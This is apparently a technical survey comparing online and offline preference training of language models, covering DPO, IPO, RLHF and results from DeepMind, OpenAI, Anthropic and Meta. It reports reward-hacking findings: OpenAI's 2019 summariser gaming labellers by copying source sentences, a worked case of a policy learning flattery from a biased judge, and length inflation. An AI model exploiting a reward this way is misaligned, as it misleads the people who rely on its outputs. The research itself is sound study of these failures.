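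Any advantage for the online arm would be surprising, because its proxy was trained on the same pairs and so added no human judgement. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that passing labels through a proxy cannot add information. An online advantage is not surprising in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the environment returns the true reward for each new action. Here, a model fitted to old labels replaces the environment, and it makes mistakes.

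### The gap at equal KL

Tang and colleagues compared the arms at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, using KL to measure how much optimization each arm had undergone. They did not account for the extra computation the online arm required. At many points during training, the golden model compared the policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent, a policy trained online with the golden model as judge.

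The offline arm got more tuning, with three learning rates, three values of β, and runs of 4,000 or 20,000 steps. The online arm used one fixed setting and ran for 4,000 steps of 32 pairs each, a total of 128,000 fresh pairs.

Win rates rose and then fell in both arms. At the same KL, the online policy was generally better, and its peak was higher on all four tasks. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two tasks. Tang and colleagues plot these curves but don't list the win rates. Later experiments on Pythia models measured a gap of about 6 points in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) and about 9 points in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026).

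The test prompts came from the training set, so the DeepMind curves measure how well each policy answers familiar prompts.

### The same data in a different order

Online data might simply cover a wider range of responses, since it comes from a succession of policies. To test this, Tang and colleagues recorded every pair an online run produced, along with the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy offline on that data.

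Training on the recorded data in its original order should reproduce the online run, because the starting point, data and updates are all the same. Training statistics from the two runs stayed within about 0.1% of each other for most of the run. This took care, because losing even one or two batches made the two learning curves diverge widely.

They then shuffled the recording, changing the order but not the prompts, responses or labels. Overall, the shuffled recording was little better than the ordinary stored pairs, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, but performance dropped sharply beyond some point.

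So the order mattered, at least for these small policies. With a shuffled recording, the starting policy soon trains on text it would almost never write, and later it trains on text it no longer writes. This is good evidence that a wide pool of responses isn't enough by itself. It is weaker evidence against the coverage theorems, which assume that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, where the order of the data makes no difference.

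### Better stored responses, worse results

To test whether the stored responses were too poor to learn from, Tang and colleagues replaced them with pairs generated entirely by the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and had the golden model label each pair. A policy trained offline on these pairs for 20,000 steps was only slightly better than the starting policy.

They regard this as a failure of the theory behind IPO, in which the trained policy should improve on whatever policy wrote the data. They suspect the usual assumption that the data policy μ gives every possible response some probability. But the theory promises less than that. The ideal IPO policy maximises its win rate against μ minus β times its KL from the reference, and it must do at least as well on this objective as μ itself. That guarantees a win rate against μ of only

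½ − β · KL(μ ‖ π_ref)

At β = 0.1, the guarantee is worth nothing once μ has moved by a KL of 5.

A further comparison varied who wrote each side of the pair.

| Authors of the two responses | Offline result |
|---|---|
| Stored pairs, close to the starting policy on both sides | Good |
| Starting policy and the online policy after 800 steps | Good; better or worse than stored pairs depending on the task |
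| Online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Poor |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, on both sides | Poor |

Offline training benefited when at least one of the two responses was close to what the starting policy would produce. Tang and colleagues suggest that such data makes early offline training resemble online training, so the policy gets one solid improvement from it. A large contrast between the two responses didn't help, and neither did high quality.

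A small example suggests another reason. Suppose the policy writes an ordinary summary 98% of the time and two excellent ones 1% of the time each. A label that compares the two excellent summaries requires only that the better one become 148 times as likely as the other. A policy can meet this requirement by writing the better one about 1.99% of the time and the other about 0.01%, while still writing the ordinary summary 98% of the time. If the label instead compares the better summary with the ordinary one, every policy that satisfies it writes the better summary about 1.5 times as often as the ordinary one. Comparisons among excellent responses contain no evidence that any of them is better than what the policy usually writes now.

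### Good judges and good writers

A policy trained with IPO or DPO can also classify pairs by its implicit reward, picking the response whose log-probability has risen more. Tang and colleagues asked whether the gap arose because the proxy was a better classifier than the offline policy.

Proxies classified 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. Proxies were also generally much more accurate on the pairs that an online run produced, though their accuracy fell as the run moved away from the stored data. That decline may explain part of the over-optimization in the online arm. The proxies' design gave them an advantage, since they read both responses together.

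But among the offline runs, a policy's accuracy on the stored pairs had little correlation with its win rate. The online policies wrote better responses, yet their accuracy on the stored pairs was just under 50%, against 60% to 70% for the offline policies. Each figure comes from 256 pairs, so the standard error is about 3 points and the online policies' accuracy may not differ from chance. No policy, online or offline, ranked pairs of its own responses significantly better than chance.

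A model can have one of the two abilities without the other. A simple example has three possible responses with true rewards 1, 0 and 3. The model initially writes each a third of the time, and there is one stored comparison, in which the first response beats the second.

| Policy after training | First (reward 1) | Second (reward 0) | Third (reward 3) | Stored pair | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
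| Good writer | 0.5% | 1.5% | 98% | Wrong | 2.9 |
| Good classifier | 60% | 20% | 20% | Right | 1.2 |

The good writer has nearly stopped producing either stored response, so which of the two fell further hardly matters to its quality.

The probabilities in the DeepMind runs are consistent with this explanation. Stored winners lost probability in every arm, most of all in the offline runs. Offline training gained its accuracy by lowering the losers' probability even more, which is the displacement described earlier. An online policy trains only on responses it is likely to write, so each update directly affects its output.

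This is a serious problem for using held-out comparison accuracy to test a DPO or IPO policy. Tang and colleagues measured accuracy on training pairs, but held-out pairs come from the same source and have the same defect. Accuracy can confirm that the optimizer is working, but it's a poor basis for choosing between policies or deciding when to stop training.

Held-out accuracy is more useful for a separate reward model, because the model is used to judge responses. Swamy and colleagues compared three kinds of reward model and found that those that predicted held-out labels better also picked better responses in best-of-n sampling. As n grew, the two rankings matched perfectly. Higher accuracy doesn't always lead to a better policy after training, however. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward models that predicted preferences with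 markedly different accuracy produced policies that performed similarly, although the tests used simulated control tasks rather than language. A survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), adds that comparisons of new responses from the current policy can reveal ranking failures that fixed comparisons miss.

### A loss without losers, and larger policies

To test whether the gap came from lowering the probability of losing responses, Tang and colleagues tried best-of-2, a loss that only raises the probability of the winner in each pair. Online training still did better, again except on Chatbot Arena, so lowering the losers' probability can't be the whole cause. But with this loss, offline training on the shuffled recording matched online training, so coverage does seem to explain the gap in this case.

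Google DeepMind also trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, using the same proxy. Larger policies reached higher peaks at a similar KL. As policies grew, the gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank slowly, and it's unclear whether it would ever close. The gap between online training and the shuffled recording shrank much faster on two of three tasks. Larger policies also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, so size was not the only change.

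The evidence against the coverage explanation therefore comes mostly from small policies trained with a contrastive loss. Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling is fundamental, but they don't think offline training is bound to do worse if developers choose or refresh its data carefully.

### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues object that on-policy sampling alone does not explain how new responses could help when their labels are recycled. They prove that, whatever the data cover, DPO and RLHF have the same best policies if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of reward functions and training is exact. If the two methods differ in practice, at least one of these conditions must fail.

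Their experiment kept the two arms very similar. Both used the DPO loss on the Reddit summaries, and the reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, with one added layer. For the online arm, they sampled 25 responses to each prompt, scored them with the reward model, and trained on the highest and lowest. They sampled all of these responses before training, whereas the DeepMind policy generated new ones after every step. The conference version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as judge.

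| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on stored pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on stored pairs, two passes | 52.2% | not given |
| DPO on fresh responses from the starting policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on stored pairs, then on fresh responses from the result | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Their explanation is that judging a summary is often simpler than writing one. A rule such as "name the main problem and stay under thirty words" is short, but a writer needs a way to satisfy it for every possible post. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions. If the reward model learns a simple rule, the second stage only has to find the best policy under that rule. The search is then limited to policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO has to search among all policies with the same limited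 data.

In a direct test by Google DeepMind, a policy with 6.9 billion parameters generated up to 25 summaries of a post. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked the best one about as well as a reward model of the policy's size, so a reward model evidently doesn't need to be large to pick good summaries.

They also designed two tasks on which judging should be no easier than writing, and online training had little or no advantage on either. For two-word summaries, DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round on fresh responses raised that to 23.2%. The other task scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a hidden human-written one. A perfect judge would have to know the hidden summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Fresh responses lowered the score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass over the stored pairs raised it to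 0.358.

Neither test is conclusive. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than long ones, so stored data cover them better, and coverage theory also predicts a small gap. On the ROUGE-L task, a reward model that can't see the hidden summary will often be wrong, so any explanation in which fresh responses need accurate labels predicts the same failure. But the ROUGE-L result is evidence against the idea that fresh responses help regardless of label quality.

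If the explanation is right, the gap should also vanish with enough comparisons. In a separate test, Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the data and found a steady gap of 10 to 12 points, larger than in their main comparison. They infer that even the full dataset is far too small for the gap to close, which leaves the prediction untested.

### DP3O: a separate judge without fresh responses

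Zhang and colleagues credit the explicit preference model, a separate judge that online methods train and DPO doesn't use. They tested this on Anthropic's dialogues, using a reward model built on Mistral-7B both to label the training pairs and to evaluate the results. The policy and the explicit preference model were both 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models.

Their method, DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimization), transfers the judge's knowledge to the policy using only stored responses. It first trains the explicit model on the stored pairs. The explicit model then estimates the probability p̂ that each stored winner really is better, and the policy trains towards the target

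α + (1 − α) · p̂

instead of towards certainty. With α = 0.5 and p̂ = 0.6, the target is 0.8. The ideal margin in implicit reward is then log 4, about 1.4, and unlike in ordinary DPO, anything wider increases the loss.

The online arm used iterative DPO. In each of three rounds, the current policy generated eight responses per prompt for a third of the prompts, and the explicit model picked the best and worst. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that used the policy's own implicit reward to pick them. Comparing the four results separates the effect of the judge from the effect of fresh responses. Each figure is the average of two win rates, one against the starting policy and one against the dataset's preferred responses.

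| Training responses | No explicit model | With explicit model |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 63.3% (DPO) | 68.0% (DP3O) |
| Fresh | 66.8% | 72.7% (iterative DPO) |

The explicit model and fresh responses improve the win rate by similar amounts. The explicit model adds 4.7 points with stored responses and 5.9 with fresh ones, while fresh responses add 3.5 points without the explicit model and 4.7 with it. The comparison isn't perfectly balanced, because DP3O uses probabilities while iterative DPO turns them into definite winners and losers. When the online arm also used probabilities, the win rate reached 74.3%.

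Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but in this experiment it closes only half the gap. It takes 1.55 hours to train, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO and 0.92 for plain DPO. Softening labels alone doesn't produce the benefit. Two methods that soften every label by the same amount scored 54.7% and 58.3%, both below plain DPO.

To find out why the explicit model judges better, they assigned the winners in the training pairs at random and trained both kinds of model for three passes. DPO memorised the meaningless labels almost perfectly, while the explicit model's loss stayed near the level of guessing. Zhang and colleagues point to the output layers of their 1.4-billion-parameter models, which have about 2,000 parameters in the explicit model and 103 million in the DPO policy. This is a weak argument, since most of a model's capacity lies in the network below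 that layer. DPO may also memorise more easily because its implicit reward adds up changes over hundreds of tokens, so the same learning rate moves it much faster.

Fresh responses can make results worse when the judge is poor. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, while plain DPO scored 37.6% and DP3O scored 39.9%.

### Observations that separate the explanations

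The shuffled recording is evidence against the judge alone explaining the gap. Its labels came from an explicit preference model and its responses came from the online run, yet small policies gained little from it. If a simpler or more accurate judge were enough, the recording should have closed most of the gap. DP3O is similar evidence against fresh responses alone being the explanation, since it improves on DPO without any. The version of iterative DPO that labelled its own responses also improved on DPO, without a separate judge.

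According to coverage theory, fresh samples make the KL penalty effective. Swamy and colleagues accept this as a contributing factor but argue that it can't be the full explanation, partly because both of their arms used the same penalty. The shared penalty is weaker evidence than it looks, because DPO's penalty acts only on the training responses and so restrains the two arms differently. HyPO supports their view better, because it penalises KL on fresh samples and still does not match full online training.

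Another of their experiments supports the DeepMind finding about data close to the starting policy. They had the starting policy write all the stored responses and GPT-4o label them. DPO on these pairs won 56.8% of comparisons, and DPO on fresh responses from the same starting policy won 58.8%, which shrank the gap to 2 points. A round on responses from the improved policy then raised the win rate to 65.2%, so most of the gain came from sampling again after the policy had changed. The number of fresh responses mattered little, since nearly tripling the prompts in the main experiment added about half a point.

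No single explanation fits all these results. Most plausibly, a separate judge extracts more from the stored labels, and sampling near the current policy applies those labels where they change the policy's output. The two effects can also work together. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) found that methods that learn from differences in a model's reward scores, rather than only from which response was preferred, also did better with on-policy than off-policy responses.

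### From T5 to current models

The basic gap between online and offline training generalizes best. It reappeared in Pythia models, which have a different architecture, with human labels instead of simulated ones, and with other judges. The finding that shuffling ruins online data is much less certain, because the effect was already weakening on two tasks at 11 billion parameters, and neither Swamy and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues repeated the shuffling test.

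The advantage of a distilled judge may also shrink with better models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, DP3O had a length-corrected win rate of 17.6% with Mistral-7B, compared with 15.1% for DPO. With Llama-3-8B, the rates were 19.3% for DP3O and 18.2% for DPO. The two methods tied on MT-Bench for both models.

Longer tasks could instead increase the advantage of online training. The T5 models trained on responses of at most 128 tokens, while current models work as agents over many more tokens. Swamy and colleagues expect the online advantage to grow on such tasks, where writing a good solution is much harder than checking one, but they did not test any.

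Developers who download a preference dataset today probably start with a worse mismatch between model and data than DeepMind's offline arm did, because their model has not first trained on both responses in every pair. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) tested for a mismatch on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts and found that every starting model tended to give its own responses a higher probability than the dataset's.

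A developer can reduce that mismatch without training online. *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on agents that carry out research tasks, used ordinary offline DPO on about 21,000 pairs, all sampled from the model it was about to train. This follows the DeepMind finding about data close to the starting policy, and avoids the need to keep sampling throughout training.

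## New labels as the policy changes: from OpenAI's 2019 summaries to a 2026 theorem

Google DeepMind's experiment used a model trained on old labels to judge the new responses. Five years earlier, OpenAI had tried the more expensive alternative of asking people to judge new responses while the policy was still training.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts or news articles and to continue book passages in a positive or vividly descriptive style. Labellers working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, saw four responses at a time and picked the best. A reward model learned from their choices, and PPO then trained the policy on two million of its own responses, with a KL penalty.

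### Labels before training and labels during it

In the offline arm, every label concerned responses from the original model. In the online arm, labellers kept judging responses from the current policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, each time from scratch on all the labels so far. By the nth training response, the number of labels had to reach

N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/T)²)

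where N₀ is the number of labels at the start, N the final number and T the two million training responses. Halfway through training, three-quarters of the additional labels were already in.

| Task | Labels in each arm | Online policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |
| Positive continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |

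The paper's introduction puts the figure for Reddit summaries at 71%, but its table of results gives 64%.

Ziegler and colleagues attribute the gap on summaries to distribution shift in the reward model. They suggest that the style tasks avoided this problem because they need little data. Policies trained on 5,000 labels did as well as those trained on 20,000, and earlier work had shown that language models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples. The researchers steered the style policies to a KL of 10 from the starting model for positive text and 6 for descriptive text, and the reward model evidently still worked at those distances.

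The result for summaries is less certain than the size of the evaluation suggests. Three people voted on each of 1,024 articles, but each policy came from a single training run. In the same evaluation, the online policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time on Reddit posts, so chance differences between runs must be large.

The winning policy had also learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, which Ziegler and colleagues took as a warning sign. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and some labellers probably checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. Copying did keep the summaries truthful. Of 30 Reddit summaries, 26 were accurate, compared with 6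 of 30 from the original model. But the need for fast labels had made quality control difficult, and the researchers didn't notice the shortcut in time to penalise it.

They concluded that developers should collect one batch of labels, train the reward model, train the policy with the reward model frozen, and only then collect the next batch. This leaves time to check the labels, and a bug in one stage no longer breaks all the others.

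### Rounds of collection at Anthropic and in simulation

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers talk with models of up to 52 billion parameters and choose between two replies at each turn. About once a week, Anthropic added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new preference models and policies.

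Their preference models had become less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of high-scoring responses in the data. A policy trained to score highly produces those responses. The new comparisons were also harder to judge. The final preference model correctly ranked 74% of pairs from the early models but only 67% of those from the online policies.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online models, but these had been trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only responses from the early models. The other drew equally from the early models, models whose best responses had been selected by an early preference model, and the online policies. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so extra data can't explain the whole advantage.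 However, the crowdworkers wrote their own side of each conversation, so the datasets differed in prompts as well as responses.

Training also makes a policy's output less varied, which would narrow the next batch of comparisons. To counter this, Bai and colleagues gave crowdworkers versions of the policy from several stages of training at once.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the process with simulated labels. In each of four rounds, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most settings used eight random seeds.

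In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL. This held even when the reward model trained only on the newest batch, which was no larger than the first, so fresh responses helped even without more training labels. Training on all four batches together worked better still. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

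New labels fixed the reward model more easily than the policy. Restarting each round from the original model worked most reliably. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had already over-optimised did not recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

### Why one batch makes the next more informative

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues prove that a large enough batch moves the policy to a region where its own responses are more informative, which makes the next update more accurate.

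The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the labeller is exact, meaning that each label has the true preference probability. Individual labels can still go either way. Policies have the linear softmax form

π_θ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(θ · φ(x, y)) / normaliser

where φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d features of the response and θ is a list of weights with length at most R. The best policy π_opt must also have this form, for some weights θ_opt, and its responses must vary in every direction of feature space. Learning then means finding θ_opt, and the error is the distance from it.

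A comparison provides information only about features on which the two responses differ, as in Zhu and colleagues' four-response example. So for each direction in feature space, we divide the variance of π_opt's responses by the variance of the current policy's. Let C_feat(r) be the largest such ratio over all directions and all policies within distance r of θ_opt. It equals 1 at r = 0 and never exceeds exp(2r). A further, mild condition limits how it grows with r.

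Suppose the policy is at distance r_k, writes n new pairs, and trains on their labels with DPO. With high probability, its next distance satisfies

r_{k+1}² ≤ A · C_feat(r_k) / n

where A collects the constants, the number of features and a logarithm. A smaller distance on the left gives a smaller C_feat on the right in the next round.

Suppose the bound is exact, C_feat(r) = exp(2r), the starting distance is 5, and n is such that the first batch halves that distance.

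| Batches labelled | Distance if each batch comes from the current policy | Distance if all batches come from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 1.25 |

C_feat falls from about 22,000 at distance 5 to 148 after one batch and 1.5 after two. From then on, coverage is nearly perfect and only the batch size limits accuracy, so the distance levels off at about 0.017. A learner that kept sampling from the reference policy would need about 21,000 batches to reach that distance.

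### The lower bound for offline learners

A slow upper bound for one offline method wouldn't rule out a better one. Kim and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound for every method that learns only from pairs written by the reference policy. Their hard case has one prompt and d possible responses. The best policy is close to uniform, but the reference policy writes some of the responses very rarely, so most pairs contain no information about them. Leaving out constants and the dependence on d, the labels needed to reach an error of ε are

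Offline: at least C_feat(R) / ε²

New labels each round: about the larger of R²/ε² and ln(R/ε) · C_feat(R)

The methods differ in the coverage term. At an error of 0.01, ln(1/ε) is about 4.6, while 1/ε² is 10,000. The paper calls this an exponential separation in overhead, but the total number of labels doesn't shrink that much, because the online learner still needs the R²/ε² labels that any precise estimate requires. With R = 5 and the same C_feat as before, the offline learner needs 220 million labels and the online one about 250,000, a ratio of roughly 880. Greater precision doesn't increase this ratio, because both totals then grow as 1/ε² and the ratio stays at C_feat(R)/R². Online learning gains little if the reference policy already covers the best policy well.

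The first batch must still contain more than C_feat(R) labels, because it too comes from the reference policy. If that policy almost never writes responses with some important feature, neither learner gets started.

The theorem is a poor guide to actual label budgets. With ten features and rewards between −1 and 1, the explicit constants in its condition on batch size multiply to more than 280,000. It may be more useful for deciding how to divide the labels among batches. If coverage worsens fast enough with distance, the best plan is a large first batch to escape poor coverage, smaller batches in the middle, and a large last batch for precision. OpenAI's 2019 schedule matched the first part of this plan, since most labels arrived early.

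Kim and colleagues also ran DPO with a reward model labelling the pairs. On Reddit summaries, averaged over five runs, the policy improved steadily through five rounds of new pairs, but five passes over the first round's pairs brought early gains and then a decline. For general chat, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started with a length-corrected win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Three rounds of new pairs raised this to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%, while three passes of offline training reached 41.3%. The direction of these results agrees with the theorem, but they can't confirm the rate it predicts because win rates don't measure distance from the best policy.

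### A sampler that needs two rounds

The repeated rounds are one way to get informative pairs when the reference policy rarely generates them. A developer could also choose the pairs deliberately. Suppose three responses are described by a single feature, with values 0, 0.1 and 1, and the reference policy nearly always generates one of the first two. When rewards are close, the information a comparison gives about the feature's weight grows with the square of the difference in feature values, so comparing 0 with 1 gives about 100 times as much information as comparing 0 with 0.1.

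The classical tool for this choice is a G-optimal design, a sampling distribution that makes the largest uncertainty in any prediction as small as possible. In the example, it picks the response with value 0 half the time and the response with value 1 the other half. Kim and colleagues adapt the idea to preferences by computing a design over responses for each prompt, then using a second design to choose how often to sample each prompt. They can compute both designs before training.

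In each of two rounds, half of the pairs come from the design and half from the current policy. The designed pairs make the first estimate reasonably accurate in every direction, so the policy after round one already covers the best policy well. That policy's own responses then make the estimate more precise on the responses the best policy is likely to give. The number of labels grows as d · R²/ε², with no coverage term. An earlier method by Xiong and colleagues uses similarly sized batches, but its number of rounds grows with d, and it has to recompute its exploration policy after each round.

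Applying the two-round sampler to a language model would be difficult because the design for a prompt requires the features of every possible response, and nobody can list every possible text. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the method can avoid computing a separate design for every prompt. Their experiments don't include the sampler.

### How often to refresh the responses

When labels are automatic, developers can sample new responses as often as they like. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta varied how often they updated the model that generated the responses. They used one copy of the model to generate responses and trained a second copy on them. After every s training updates, they copied the second copy's weights to the first. Training is fully online when s = 1, semi-online when s is larger, and offline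 when the first copy is never updated.

All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also generated the responses for the offline runs. For mathematics, a program checked answers against known solutions, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect response. For chat, a reward model scored several responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the pair. The last row of the table shows GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that rewards each response according to how much better it scores than the average response to the same prompt.

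| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
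| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The first three columns are accuracies on mathematics tests. The chat columns show a length-corrected win rate judged by GPT-4 and an Arena-Hard score judged by GPT-4o.

On mathematics, refreshing after every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. The differences among the refreshed runs are within the noise, with standard errors of more than 1 point on Math500 and about 5 points on AMC23. The mathematics results are also the cleanest evidence for new labels, because a program that checks answers comes close to the theorem's exact labeller.

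Chat was more sensitive to the refresh interval s. With s = 10, the policy nearly matched online training on AlpacaEval but trailed it by 7 points on Arena-Hard. With s = 100, training was too unstable to be useful at the chat settings. Chat training used only 1,000 prompts, and each full pass took 32 updates, so an interval of 100 meant about three passes with responses from an outdated copy of the policy. An interval measured in updates is therefore hard to transfer between tasks. Based on the theorem, it may be better to track how far the policy has moved since the last refresh.

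A longer interval lets many machines write responses in parallel without waiting for the latest weights. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this to help most with large models, where writing responses takes a lot of compute.

Developers also have to decide whether to update the reference policy between rounds. Kim and colleagues advise against penalising departures from the previous round's policy, because this counts the reward again in every round. At β = 0.5, if two responses start out equally likely and one has a reward higher by 1, the better one gets 88% of their combined probability after one round and 99.995% after five. REBEL, which updates its reference this way, reached 43.8% on AlpacaEval in round three and slipped to 42.9% in round five. Lanchantin and colleagues found the opposite problem in mathematics, where a fixed reference made responses more likely to get shorter and accuracy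 more likely to fall. The two findings may reflect different goals, since concentrating on correct answers does little harm in mathematics, whereas Kim and colleagues want the policy to match a target distribution that keeps some variety.

### Slow labellers and the errors of a single judge

People can't judge new responses every ten updates, so nearly all the recent experiments use a model as labeller. This makes the theorem's assumption of an exact labeller its weakest point. Kim and colleagues note that a policy trained on a flawed labeller converges to that labeller's preferences, and that a policy trained repeatedly on one AI judge can overfit to it.

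Suppose a judge overrates flattery by 0.2, and 5% of the reference policy's responses are flattering. If flattering responses are otherwise no better or worse than the rest, the optimal policy for that judge at β = 0.1 flatters 28% of the time. Better coverage only brings the trained policy closer to this figure. In Meta's chat runs, the reward model similarly favoured long answers, and responses grew longer in online and semi-online training. Meta limited this effect by using a length-adjusted score to choose the final version of each policy. Human judges have such biases too, as the copied summaries of 2019 showed.

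One compromise is to have a cheap judge label responses continually and an expert correct it now and then. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested this on short stories by Qwen3-8B and on plans for alignment research by Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge was a copy of the model being trained. The expert scored each sampled response and wrote a detailed assessment of it.

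Without expert feedback, the policy began to over-optimise against the judge within a few hundred steps. For stories, it gained only 8% of the improvement achieved by training directly on the expert's scores, and for research plans it gained 39%. Ye and Benton then fine-tuned the judge at regular intervals on the expert's assessments of the newest responses. For stories, this recovered about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments than direct training, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For research plans, it recovered all of the improvement with 10 times fewer.

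Putting the expert's guidance in the judge's prompt was cheaper but recovered at most 35%, and for stories most of that came before the second correction. Over-optimisation began sooner when the judge was trained only on the expert's scores, without the written reasons. The "expert" in both tasks was a stronger Claude model, which can assess thousands of responses by the same standard. Ye and Benton did not test human experts, who would probably be less consistent and would take far longer to write each assessment.

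## When stored responses do as well as fresh ones

Nearly every comparison so far favoured responses from the policy in training. Sun, Li and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology found that some models learn more from stored responses, and in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* they try to predict which ones.

### Llama-3 and Zephyr on the same prompts

The experiments used DPO to train three models on UltraFeedback prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through preference tuning, while Zephyr-7B and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) had only been trained to imitate example conversations. The stored responses came from many language models. For the on-policy runs, the model being trained wrote two new responses to every prompt at the start of each round. PairRM, a small preference model, picked the winner in both the stored and the new pairs. The table gives length-corrected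 win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| First round | Second round | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.59% | 8.12% | 5.81% |
| Stored | None | 27.73% | 20.77% | 5.97% |
| On-policy | None | 34.04% | 13.70% | 4.21% |
| Stored | Stored | 27.83% | 23.77% | 6.44% |
| Stored | On-policy | 40.57% | 33.28% | 4.92% |
| On-policy | Stored | 36.36% | 22.22% | 5.73% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.52% | 19.16% | 5.55% |

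In one round, on-policy data raised Llama-3's win rate by 9.45 points, while stored data raised it by 3.14. Zephyr gained only 5.58 points from on-policy data and 12.65 from stored data. Once Zephyr had trained on stored data, however, it gained far more from its own responses than from stored ones, as Llama-3 had. Phi-2 got slightly worse when trained on its own responses, but its win rates are too low for this to mean much. One point on this test corresponds to about eight prompts.

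Part of Zephyr's gain may come from learning to write longer answers. Its average answer grew from 824 characters to 1,903 after a round of training on stored data, but only to 1,278 after a round of training on its own responses. The win rate corrects for length, but probably not perfectly.

### Varied data first, good data later

Sun and colleagues divide preference tuning into two stages. In the first, preference injection, a model rarely writes anything the judge would score highly, so it learns most from varied responses by other models. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it can already write good responses and gains more from high-quality data.

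To separate these properties from freshness, they had Llama-3 write a dataset for Zephyr. Llama-3's responses were less varied than the stored ones but better, and GPT-4 preferred them to the stored winners 58.84% of the time. When Zephyr trained on this dataset in the first round, it gained 5.41 points, about as much as from its own responses and far less than from the stored data. When it trained on this dataset after a round of stored data, it gained 8.55 points, compared with 3.00 from a second round of stored data and 12.51 from its own responses.

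High-quality responses did not help Zephyr much at the start, but they helped a good deal later. Quality can't explain why Zephyr's own responses did best in the later round, because Zephyr by then scored 20.77% on AlpacaEval, below the 24.59% of the model that wrote the rival dataset. On-policy sampling seems to have some value beyond response quality.

The evidence for variety is weaker. Sun and colleagues measure it by the gap in log-probability between the two responses in a pair, which can also grow simply because the responses differ in length. The stored responses also came from many authors, while Llama-3 wrote both responses in every pair in the other dataset.

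To find the boundary between the stages, they take two stored responses and two from the current policy for each prompt, and the preference model compares each stored response with each new one. If the policy's responses win more than half of these comparisons, training uses them; otherwise it uses the stored data. With 2,000 prompts, the test takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of training.

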